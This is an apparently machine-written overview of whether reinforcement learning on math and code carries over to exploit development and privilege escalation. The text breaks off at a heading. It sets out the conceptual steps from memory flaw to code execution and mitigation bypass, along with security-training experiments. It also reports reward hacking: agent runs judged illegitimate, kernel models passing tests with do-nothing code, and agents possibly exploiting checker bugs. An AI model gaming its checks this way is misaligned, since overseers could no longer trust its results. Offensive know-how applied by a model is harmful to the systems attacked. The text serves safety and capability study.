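# Reinforcement learning from code and mathematics applied to exploit development and other offensive cyber tasks

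## Reinforcement learning from checkable results, and the steps from software flaw to exploit

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by trial and error on tasks whose results a program can check. Developers have used it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a program can easily compare an answer with the known one or run code against tests. Exploit development means turning a software flaw into a way of breaking that software's security. It uses some of the same skills as mathematics and programming, since an attacker has to read code, work out exactly what a machine will do with it, and test the result.

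Language models already do part of the work of attacking software, so it matters in practice how far ability gained in mathematics and code carries over to that work. Automated systems built on these models found most of the security flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in April 2026, according to figures cited in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026).

### How the training works

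A language model first learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions written by people or by a stronger model. Imitation is efficient, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, argues that human examples also limit what the model can learn.

To use RLVR, a developer supplies tasks and a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The developer doesn't have to supply example solutions or a method for solving the tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and the verifier scores each attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

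The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. The usual practice until then, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scored attempts with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that returns a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero for anything else. For grade-school arithmetic problems, the function extracted the final number from the response and compared it with the answer key. Adding the reward model's scores back in made the results worse. Training raised test scores on the skill being trained but did not reliably raise the average over all the benchmarks.

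### The group-relative method

A bare score of one or zero is hard to learn from, because success on an easy problem means much less than success on a hard one. Reinforcement learning algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline, and the result of that comparison is the "advantage" of the attempt. Proximal policy optimization, the older standard algorithm, estimates its baseline with another neural network, typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. An attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the advantage

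*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

and every token of that attempt, meaning every word or fragment of a word, gets the same value. GRPO makes no attempt to work out which line of a solution was the clever one. A cap on how far a single update can shift the probabilities helps to keep training stable.

Take a question with a definite answer: how many positive whole numbers divide 360? There are 24. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two of them end in 24. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73. Each wrong attempt gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the two correct solutions and lowers it for the six wrong ones, with a third of the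 force on each. (Dividing by the sample standard deviation instead gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

*SPPO* (2026), a paper on a competing algorithm, derives the general rule for rewards of this kind. If a share *p* of the group is correct, a success earns √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a failure −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rare success therefore counts for a great deal:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
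|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model also learns nothing when all eight attempts succeed, but that hardly matters because it can already solve the problem.

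Groups that provide no training signal are common. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and found that 28–45% of training batches carried no signal. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four attempts at grade-school problems. Every attempt failed in 55% of the groups, and every attempt succeeded in another 14.5%. On a hard task that a model solves once in a hundred tries, every attempt would fail in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64.

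Larger groups help. Nie and colleagues trained a model that started at about 25% accuracy, and it reached 28% with four attempts per question and 82% with eight. They also tried a fixed score of +1 for any correct attempt and −1 for any wrong one, which keeps some training signal even when a whole group fails. With that score, the model reached 74% with groups of four. But training mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions already within its range. Its success rate on a single try rose by about 12 percentage points, while its chance of at least one success in a hundred tries rose by about two.

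This is one reason developers often do supervised fine-tuning first. Reinforcement learning, as Normann and colleagues put it, "can only reinforce trajectories that occasionally succeed", and fine-tuning on worked examples can get a model to succeed occasionally. Choosing tasks of the right difficulty serves the same purpose, which is why He and colleagues trained on problems of middling difficulty.

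### What it did for mathematics and code

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, but it was not yet RLVR because a learned reward model still scored the attempts. GRPO modestly improved a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checks. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, where a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped supervised fine-tuning. It trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or more than five million attempts in total. Its accuracy on a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began checking its work and starting again with a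 different approach, without having been given examples of either. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek restored supervised fine-tuning for the final DeepSeek-R1, using a few thousand examples.

By September 2026 RLVR was still a central method for mathematics and code, and developers had extended it to agents, as *MInTRL* (2026) recounts. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. It needs a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. The scaffold in effect determines what the model can do. Normann and colleagues warn that if the scaffold changes between training and testing, a failure may come from the mismatch rather than a weakness in the model.

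Competition problems are no longer much of a test for AI models. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

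Progress in software has also been fast, and is becoming harder to measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an engineer 12 hours. The estimate's uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to tell strong models apart. By November, METR (2026) judged a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be "a substantial step above" its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that such abilities were becoming more difficult to measure.

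Models did less well on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. All of these results are for finished systems, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than from everything else that went into the models.

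### When the check rewards the wrong thing

A verifier can be too strict or too lenient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of excessive strictness, in which a model solves a problem but gets no credit because it writes the answer in an unexpected format. Developers can fix this with software that recognizes equivalent expressions.

A verifier that is too lax does more harm, because training then reinforces the incorrect solutions it accepts. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI observed this with neural reward models in large training runs and therefore did not use them for reasoning tasks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the main advantage of RLVR is that there is no flawed reward model to fool, and the only remaining failure is a solution that passes the check without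 being correct, for instance by taking advantage of weak test cases.

METR reviewed runs on software tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to a second-hand account in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These runs were tests, not training, but training with the same checks would have rewarded the illegitimate ones.

A proof checker is about as strict as a verifier gets, but the Lean community blog still listed four things to establish before anyone should trust Alpöge's proof. One was that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines really was the Riemann hypothesis, not a similar statement. Another was that several independently written checkers accepted the proof, since a checker is itself a program and may have bugs. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of those checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became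 very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that a short burst of them was found in Lean's trusted core and in other checkers. Some people began to wonder whether an agent told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in the checker instead, which would be both reward hacking and software hacking. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without explicit instructions.

### From flaw to exploit

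A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security rules. An exploit is an input or program that uses the flaw to break them, for example by running code the attacker has no right to run. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit involve very different work, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around that difference.

Security specialists also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is unknown to those who could fix it. An N-day is public and usually has a fix, but the fix has not yet been installed on some systems. N-days are easier targets because the flaw has already been found and the published fix often points to its cause.

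Suppose a photo viewer is written in C, which leaves memory management to the programmer. The viewer reserves a small space for a picture's caption, then copies the caption from the file without checking its length. A caption too long for that space overwrites adjacent memory.

Someone first has to find the flaw, which here is one missing check in a large body of code. They can do this by reading the code without running it, but they may be wrong.

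The next step is to determine whether an outsider can reach the flaw. The file must be valid enough for the viewer to open, and it must make the program run the faulty copy. If another function trims every caption beforehand, the flaw is real but harmless. Checking this requires understanding how distant parts of the program fit together.

Triggering the flaw means building a file whose caption overflows, which typically crashes the viewer. That file is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real. Someone who only wants the bug fixed can more or less stop there. Little precision is needed up to this point, since almost any overlong caption will work.

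Gaining control over memory is the first step that requires precision. The attacker has to choose what gets written into the neighbouring memory and make sure the program then uses it. Starting with an overflow of a few bytes, the attacker works up to stronger abilities, called primitives, such as reading or writing at any chosen address. This depends on where the running program has placed its data, what the processor holds at that instant, and which values survive the copying, none of which appears in the source code. A wrong guess usually just causes another crash.

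Then there are the mitigations, the built-in defences that make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. Wang and colleagues describe the common ones:

- A stack canary is a secret value next to a function's return address, the note that tells the program where to continue. An overflow that reaches the address will normally overwrite the canary too, and the program notices.
- Address space layout randomization moves code and data to unpredictable places each time the program starts, so an attacker cannot prepare the addresses in advance.
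- A sandbox confines a program, or one part of it, so that taking it over gives access to very little else.

Each of these defenses removes something a simple attack relies on. To get past them, an attacker often needs more primitives, or a second vulnerability that leaks the missing information, and all the pieces must work together in a single run.

The last step is unauthorized code execution, in which the attacker's own instructions run with privileges the attacker should not have. If those are only an ordinary user's privileges, the attacker may repeat the steps to go from limited access to full control of the machine, which is called privilege escalation.

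Each step is harder than the one before, largely because it must also meet the requirements of all the earlier steps. The input that gives the attacker control must still reach the flaw, and bypassing the defences must not disrupt that control. If an agent got through each of the six steps half of the time, it would complete one attempt in 64. Under GRPO, all the attempts in a group of eight would then fail 88% of the time, and those groups would provide no training signal.

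Not every attack follows these steps. Normann and colleagues study privilege escalation through reused passwords, careless permissions and similar mistakes in how someone set up a machine. These attacks don't involve memory corruption, and the hard part is exploring an unfamiliar system and recognizing what is wrong.

### Fuzzing and memory-error detectors

Software testers had automated much of the first half of this sequence long before language models could read code. They used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further, which gets deeper into the program without requiring any understanding of its purpose. A fuzzer finds, reaches and triggers a flaw in a single step. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, does this continuously for open-source projects.

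Crashes alone are a poor signal because a program can read or write the wrong memory and keep running. Testers therefore build a version of the program with a memory-error detector, or sanitizer, which adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at the first violation it catches. The sanitizer and the fuzzer's inputs together form a bug oracle, which is a verifier for software flaws. It could provide a reward for reinforcement learning, much as an answer key does in mathematics.

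A sanitizer reports that a program broke a rule about memory, but not whether an attacker could exploit the error. It also makes this harder to determine, because it halts the program at the point where an exploit would begin. Wang and colleagues took many of their test cases from OSS-Fuzz and had to rebuild all of those programs with the sanitizers off before anyone could exploit them.

They needed a different verifier for success, and borrowed one from capture-the-flag tasks, security exercises in which the player proves a break-in by retrieving a hidden string, or flag. Each target held a freshly generated flag that an agent could read only by running code with privileges it should not have had. An agent might still capture the flag through an easier flaw than the intended one, so a second AI system checked the record of every attempt to confirm that the agent had used the intended flaw.

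Every agent in that benchmark started with an input that triggered the vulnerability, which a fuzzer would otherwise have to find. Even with standard defences switched off, the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, produced working exploits for only 157 of the 898 flaws within the two-hour limit.

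## Why training on code and mathematics might transfer to exploitation, and why it might not

"Transfer" can mean two things. The method claim is that the training method that worked for mathematics and code might also work for security tasks. The ability claim is that a model trained on mathematics and code might get better at exploitation without any security training. The difference matters for limiting offensive skill. If only the method claim is true, developers can avoid building an exploit-writing model by choosing not to train one. If the ability claim is true, training a model to program better also gives it some offensive skill.

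### Verifiers for security tasks

The method claim depends on whether a program can recognize a successful attack. Brumley (2026), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also works for the security company Bugcrowd, argues in *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* that it often can. He reports that models readily claim to have hacked a target when they haven't, so he has the model submit an input, which a grading program runs against the target. The table compares the usual verifiers for mathematics and code with three for security.

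| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check (mathematics) | The final answer matches the known one | Whether the reasoning was sound |
| Unit tests (code) | The program gives the right output on the chosen inputs | What it does on other inputs |
| Proof checker (mathematics) | Every step follows from the rules | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
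| Crash detector (security) | An input makes the program break a memory rule | Whether an attacker could use the fault, and which flaw caused it |
| Captured flag (security) | The agent obtained a hidden string | Whether it took the intended route |
| Confirmed root access (security) | The agent fully controls the machine | Which weakness it used |

The verifiers for security tasks compare fairly well with those for code and mathematics. A captured flag works like a math answer check but is harder to pass by luck, because a model might guess an answer like 24 but won't guess a long random string. A crash detector is closer to a unit test, because a pass shows little beyond what happened in one run.

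Researchers already use all three. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how several security benchmarks score agents. Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, compares the agent's answer with a known string. CyberGym uses real vulnerabilities that developers have since fixed, and runs the agent's input on the program before and after the fix. The input must trigger the memory-error detector only in the old version, which ties the crash to that flaw. Researchers trained PrivEsc-LLM, a model for privilege escalation, to gain root access, meaning full control of a Unix-like machine.

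### What a security verifier can miss

One obstacle to training models for exploitation is that a model rewarded for crashing programs may learn only to crash them, and a crash is not an exploit. In tests that Brumley describes, Gemini and Kimi models triggered roughly half of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, but turned none of them into code execution. He proposes matching the verifier to the skill. To teach a model to take control of a program, he would reward the model only when the program does something it should be unable to do, such as launching another program.

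Many flaws have no bug oracle. Chen and colleagues point out that CyberGym covers mostly memory errors in C and C++. If a website shows one customer another customer's invoices, a memory-error detector will report nothing, because every memory access was legal. Detecting the fault requires information about what the program was supposed to do, which no general-purpose tool has. Anthropic has studied logic bugs of this kind separately. Another benchmark, BountyBench, uses handwritten verifiers for 40 real vulnerabilities in nine categories of risk. This works, but every new task takes expert time, so it's only a partial answer.

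Real programs also contain several flaws, including some that nobody knows about. If every crash earns the same reward, a model can collect it repeatedly from the easiest flaw. If the verifier accepts only the expected flaw, a model earns nothing for finding a different, equally real one. CyberGym's before-and-after test has this second problem, because an input that triggers a different flaw still crashes the program after the expected one is fixed. Careful preparation doesn't prevent unknown flaws. Brumley reports that half of the hand-made programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained vulnerabilities that the organizers hadn't known about.

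Brumley proposes asking the model to audit the whole program without telling it how many flaws there are, and crediting every real flaw it finds. The grader groups inputs that trigger the same flaw, using the record of which functions were running when the program crashed. It then measures recall, the share of all confirmed flaws that the model found, and precision, the share of its submissions that were valid. Measuring precision keeps the model from scoring well by submitting many worthless inputs. The grouping is the weak point because two flaws can cause crashes in the same function, and one flaw can cause crashes in several.

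Realistic environments are also slow and expensive to run. Checking a number against an answer key takes a fraction of a second, whereas an exploit attempt may need a whole browser or operating system. Chen and colleagues say evaluation on CyberGym takes over $40,000 in model fees and more than 1,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. They also cite a collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla in which hundreds of runs, costing about $4,000, yielded two working exploits. At that price per run, giving a model as many attempts at exploits as DeepSeek-R1-Zero had at its training problems would cost tens of millions of dollars, though a developer running its own model would pay less than the public price. The supply of environments has grown, however. Brumley says he provides some companies with up to 10,000 a month, built from newly discovered flaws in open-source software. Cost probably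 limits which developers can do this training, rather than preventing it altogether.

Rewarding a model for passing unit tests can also encourage reward hacking. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. Models often pass the tests for this task by having an existing library do the arithmetic and adding a kernel that does nothing useful. Two earlier specialized models did this more often than the general models they came from, which suggests that their training had encouraged the shortcut. Woo and colleagues added a rule-based check for library calls and a second language model to judge whether the kernel did real work, and their model used the shortcut far less. The AI system that reviewed every captured flag in ExploitGym served a similar purpose. Reward hacking also somewhat weakens the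 ability claim, since part of a model's improvement on coding tests may come from getting better at passing tests rather than at coding.

### When success is rare

Even a perfect verifier teaches nothing under GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴

which is about 6% when *p* is 0.1%, and about 73% when *p* is 2%.

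| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 27% | 200 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 50 |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |

General coding ability can make security training possible where it would otherwise teach a model next to nothing, even if the model is still nowhere near writing exploits reliably. Suppose an exploit takes six steps and a model gets through each of them 32% of the time. It will complete about one attempt in a thousand. A model that programs better and gets through each step 52% of the time will complete about one in fifty. Its success rate per step is 1.6 times as high, but nearly twelve times as many groups of attempts contain a success to learn from.

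*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that a weak starting model can also get stuck when a wrong line of reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, because training may strengthen the wrong reasoning instead.

Partial credit is one way to train a model on tasks where it rarely succeeds. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned an old browser game about sorting robots into puzzles in a programming language that no model had seen before. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model failed every problem in all 128 attempts, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. When the researchers instead rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, the model began to learn but soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. They then switched back to pass-or-fail rewards,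 and its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps before rising sharply to nearly 100%. The same recipe failed on a harder family, where the model never produced a complete solution.

Exploit development has intermediate steps that can earn partial credit. ExploitBench, the benchmark behind Brumley's V8 results, scores 16 separate capabilities, from triggering a flaw to running arbitrary code. A developer could reward the lower ones first, though the failure on the harder puzzles shows that this won't always be enough.

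### Whether RLVR adds ability

The success on the robot puzzles conflicts with a well-known argument that RLVR doesn't give models any new ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with the base models they started from, using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

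Yue and colleagues examined competition problems and found that the base model could solve nearly all of those its RLVR-trained version could. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's reasoning, widened that range.

Some researchers attribute the base models' advantage to the way it was measured, because a model given hundreds of tries at a mathematics problem may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every number of attempts. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the base model's reasoning by hand, and among the hardest grade-school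 problems it answered, they found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. Luck is an even weaker explanation in programming, where the base models also overtook the trained ones, because a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

A more convincing reply is that the gains are real but hidden by losses on other problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 passes through the same set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average score on two hard benchmarks barely changed with one try per problem, from 37.3% to 37.7%, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 tries. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that had previously been solvable.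 The researchers blame excessive practice on problems the model could already solve. When they trained it only on problems where it had just failed every attempt, using a fixed penalty so that it could still learn from those failures, it beat its base model at 256 tries on the hard benchmarks.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) adds support for the sceptical side. Yang compared 20 released reasoning models with their predecessors on physics and mathematics. The trained models gained mostly by finishing before they ran out of tokens and by being right more often when they did finish. Problems that the predecessor had got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points. Even that figure could overstate the gain from new abilities, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve. When Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models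 had solved, 3.5% held up. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly found that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed which answers a model was likely to give but not how it represented reasoning errors internally.

The answer also seems to depend on the task and the size of the model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, reproduced the crossover on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. The base version caught up with the trained version at 64 attempts, but at 32 billion parameters it never did. On logic-grid puzzles, which models probably see less of in pretraining, RLVR widened the range of solvable problems at both sizes. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus, consistent with these results, that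 RLVR mainly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce something new near the edge of its ability.

The dispute matters less for exploitation than it might seem, because gains in reliability multiply over a chain of steps. Raising the success rate on each of six steps from 50% to 80% takes a model from one complete exploit in 64 attempts to about one in four, without teaching it anything new. The sceptical findings also come largely from problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment might lead to new kinds of reasoning, and exploit development involves that kind of interaction.

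### What carries over between kinds of reasoning

The ability claim rests on skills that programming and exploitation share. Both require tracing program state, which means working out what each variable and region of memory holds as a program runs. A programmer does this to find a bug, and an attacker does it to learn what an overflow will overwrite. Both guess why a program misbehaves, design an input to test the guess, and use a debugger to pause the program and inspect its memory. On long tasks, both also have to recover from errors without losing track of what they've already ruled out.

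Mathematics is less directly connected, mostly through careful reasoning over many steps. However, Brumley describes one exploit in which Anthropic's Mythos predicted the output of a browser's random-number generator. He also describes a student, Richard Zhu, who came to hacking from mathematics competitions and won Pwn2Own, a leading hacking contest, two years later. But Zhu spent those years practising on harder and harder security problems, so his story supports the method claim at least as well as the ability claim.

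Cheng and colleagues tested transfer more systematically by training models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time, then testing them on the others. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved readily after training on other fields, but scores in logic, "simulation" and questions about tables improved little unless the model had trained on that field.

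The simulation result is the most relevant to exploitation because it tests tracing program state. In those problems, a model has to predict a program's output, or work out its input, without running it. On the hard version, training on other fields, including writing code, helped very little. This may matter less in practice, because an agent with a debugger can look up many of the values it would otherwise have to work out. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes good code understands exactly what the code does.

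*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 released models with their base versions on 16 benchmarks. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they were trained on and lost 3.19 in others, though individual results outside the training field ranged from −28 to +24. Training on either code or mathematics improved results in both. Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics, while those trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 in mathematics and 4.8 in code. Neither kind of training helped with knowledge-heavy questions about law, finance or medicine. Hu and colleagues also trained a small model on 40,000 problems from one field at a time. Mathematics again helped with code, and neither helped with the knowledge-heavy questions.

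Exploitation needs both reasoning and specific knowledge. Working out the effect of an overflow is a structured problem, much like mathematics. But practice on mathematics is unlikely to teach a model how a particular operating system arranges its memory. The model has to have learned that from its pretraining text, or look it up.

Other studies disagree about the details. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training often lowered coding scores, and that code training helped with most other fields if the model had already learned to follow instructions, but not if it was a base model. *When Domains Interact* (2026) supports Cheng and colleagues' finding that mathematics benefits from almost any training, while logic and puzzles need training specific to them. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, although the model stayed poor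 at the games.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) comes closer to bug hunting. It describes models trained to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements, which is a bit like finding an input that breaks a program. Reinforcement learning on this task raised scores on grade-school arithmetic from 83% to 88%, while supervised fine-tuning alone left them at 82%. This shows transfer from finding counterexamples to ordinary mathematics, but the ability claim needs transfer in the opposite direction.

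The difficulty of a training task is a poor guide to whether it will transfer. Sun and colleagues' model couldn't solve a family of robot puzzles that involved spotting a pattern of colours, so they tried training it on easier puzzles first. It mastered the family almost completely after practising on other pattern puzzles, but not after practising on equally hard puzzles that treated the colours as numbers. If exploitation works the same way, debugging memory errors should prepare a model better than competition programming, however hard the programming problems are.

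An exploit also requires several skills to work together, and the evidence that models can combine skills they learned separately is mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues had better results with code. After they trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, it solved 60–70% of problems with combinations it had never seen. They suggest that programs combine more easily because a programmer can join two working parts, whereas a mathematician may need a new strategy. Their model's success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different approach.

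Training on combined problems helps models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined mathematics problems in pairs, with the answer to the first feeding into the second. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69% on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78%, compared with 58%. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds that a model may need to see a few combinations before reinforcement learning starts. When its fine-tuning data included two-part examples, the model learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could already do each part.

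Training on ordinary code should therefore help most with exploits that combine familiar techniques in new ways, and least where a defence calls for an approach unlike anything in the training. To chain many steps reliably, a model will probably need training on whole exploits as well as the separate skills.

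## Experiments that train models on security tasks

The most direct test of the method claim is to run RLVR on security tasks and measure what changes. Researchers did this several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small open-weight models. They chose privilege escalation and capture-the-flag tasks, where a program can easily check success. The models became much better at tasks similar to those they trained on, but their gains on other tasks were smaller and less consistent.

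### PrivEsc-LLM

The best-controlled of these experiments produced PrivEsc-LLM. Normann and colleagues, at TU Wien in Vienna, started from Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. An agent built on the model logs in to a Linux machine as an ordinary user and tries to gain root access. In each round, the model reads the results so far and issues one or more commands. The verifier confirms success by checking that the agent can read a random secret in a file that only root can open.

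The researchers trained the model on program-generated machines, each with a weakness from one of ten families, such as a password left in a file or a scheduled script that ordinary users can edit. They first trained the model to imitate a larger model's successful runs, then used reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

The researchers tested the model on 12 scenarios from an earlier benchmark, running each one 10 times. Ten of the scenarios belonged to families the model had practised, but the researchers kept the test's passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs out of the training data, so the model couldn't succeed by remembering a particular solution. They picked the final version of the model before the test, using a separate set of generated machines.

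The original model gained root within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs. Supervised fine-tuning raised that to 79.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger general-purpose model, succeeded in all 120 runs. With only five rounds allowed, PrivEsc-LLM succeeded in 78.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%.

An untrained model from the same family with 14 billion parameters reached only 51.7%, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement also held when the researchers repeated the test with three differently worded prompts and 240 new runs for each. PrivEsc-LLM scored between 88.3% and 91.7%, while the original model scored between 21.7% and 42.1%. These results suggest that the trained model's true success rate is nearer 90% than 93%.

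Training the final version cost an estimated $121, excluding the other variants the researchers tried. Each successful run cost about 1/83 as much as with Claude. In *Training Specialist Models*, presented at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, Avery similarly concluded that a small specialist model can outperform far larger general ones at one malware task.

### Transfer within and between families

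All eight of PrivEsc-LLM's failures came from one scenario, which involves Docker, a program for running software in isolated containers. The researchers had deliberately left that family out of the training. Separating it from the other 11 scenarios changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Other 11 scenarios, successful runs | Docker scenario, successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after supervised fine-tuning | 95 of 110 | 0 of 10 |
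| PrivEsc-LLM (after reinforcement learning) | 110 of 110 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B, without this training | 87 of 110 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without this training | 110 of 110 | 10 of 10 |

The model solved every new case in the families it had practised. This is transfer, though only to similar problems. In one family, for example, the model has to notice that an ordinary program runs with root privileges and find a way to exploit that. The test programs differed from those in training, so the model had to recognize the general weakness and then find the right command for an unfamiliar case. It may already have known something about those programs from pretraining.

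Reinforcement learning eliminated every remaining failure outside the Docker scenario. Most had come from two scenarios in which the fine-tuned model tried too few passwords or ran out of rounds partway through a longer attack. The fine-tuned model already solved both scenarios in about half of its runs, so the improvement fits the view that RLVR mainly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can sometimes do.

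In each failed run of the Docker scenario, the agent noticed that it had access to Docker and usually gained root inside a new container. It then failed to turn that into control of the host machine, and used up its remaining rounds on repeated attempts. Normann and colleagues suspect that the small model knew too little about Docker. Gemma 4 31B, which is nearly eight times larger, solved the scenario every time without their training, even though it did worse than PrivEsc-LLM on the other scenarios.

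That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence on transfer between families. The researchers withheld only one family and tested it ten times. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 51%, and the difference from the fine-tuned model's zero successes could be due to chance. One other scenario had no close counterpart in training, but the original model could already solve it, so it provides no evidence about transfer.

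### Cryptographic puzzles

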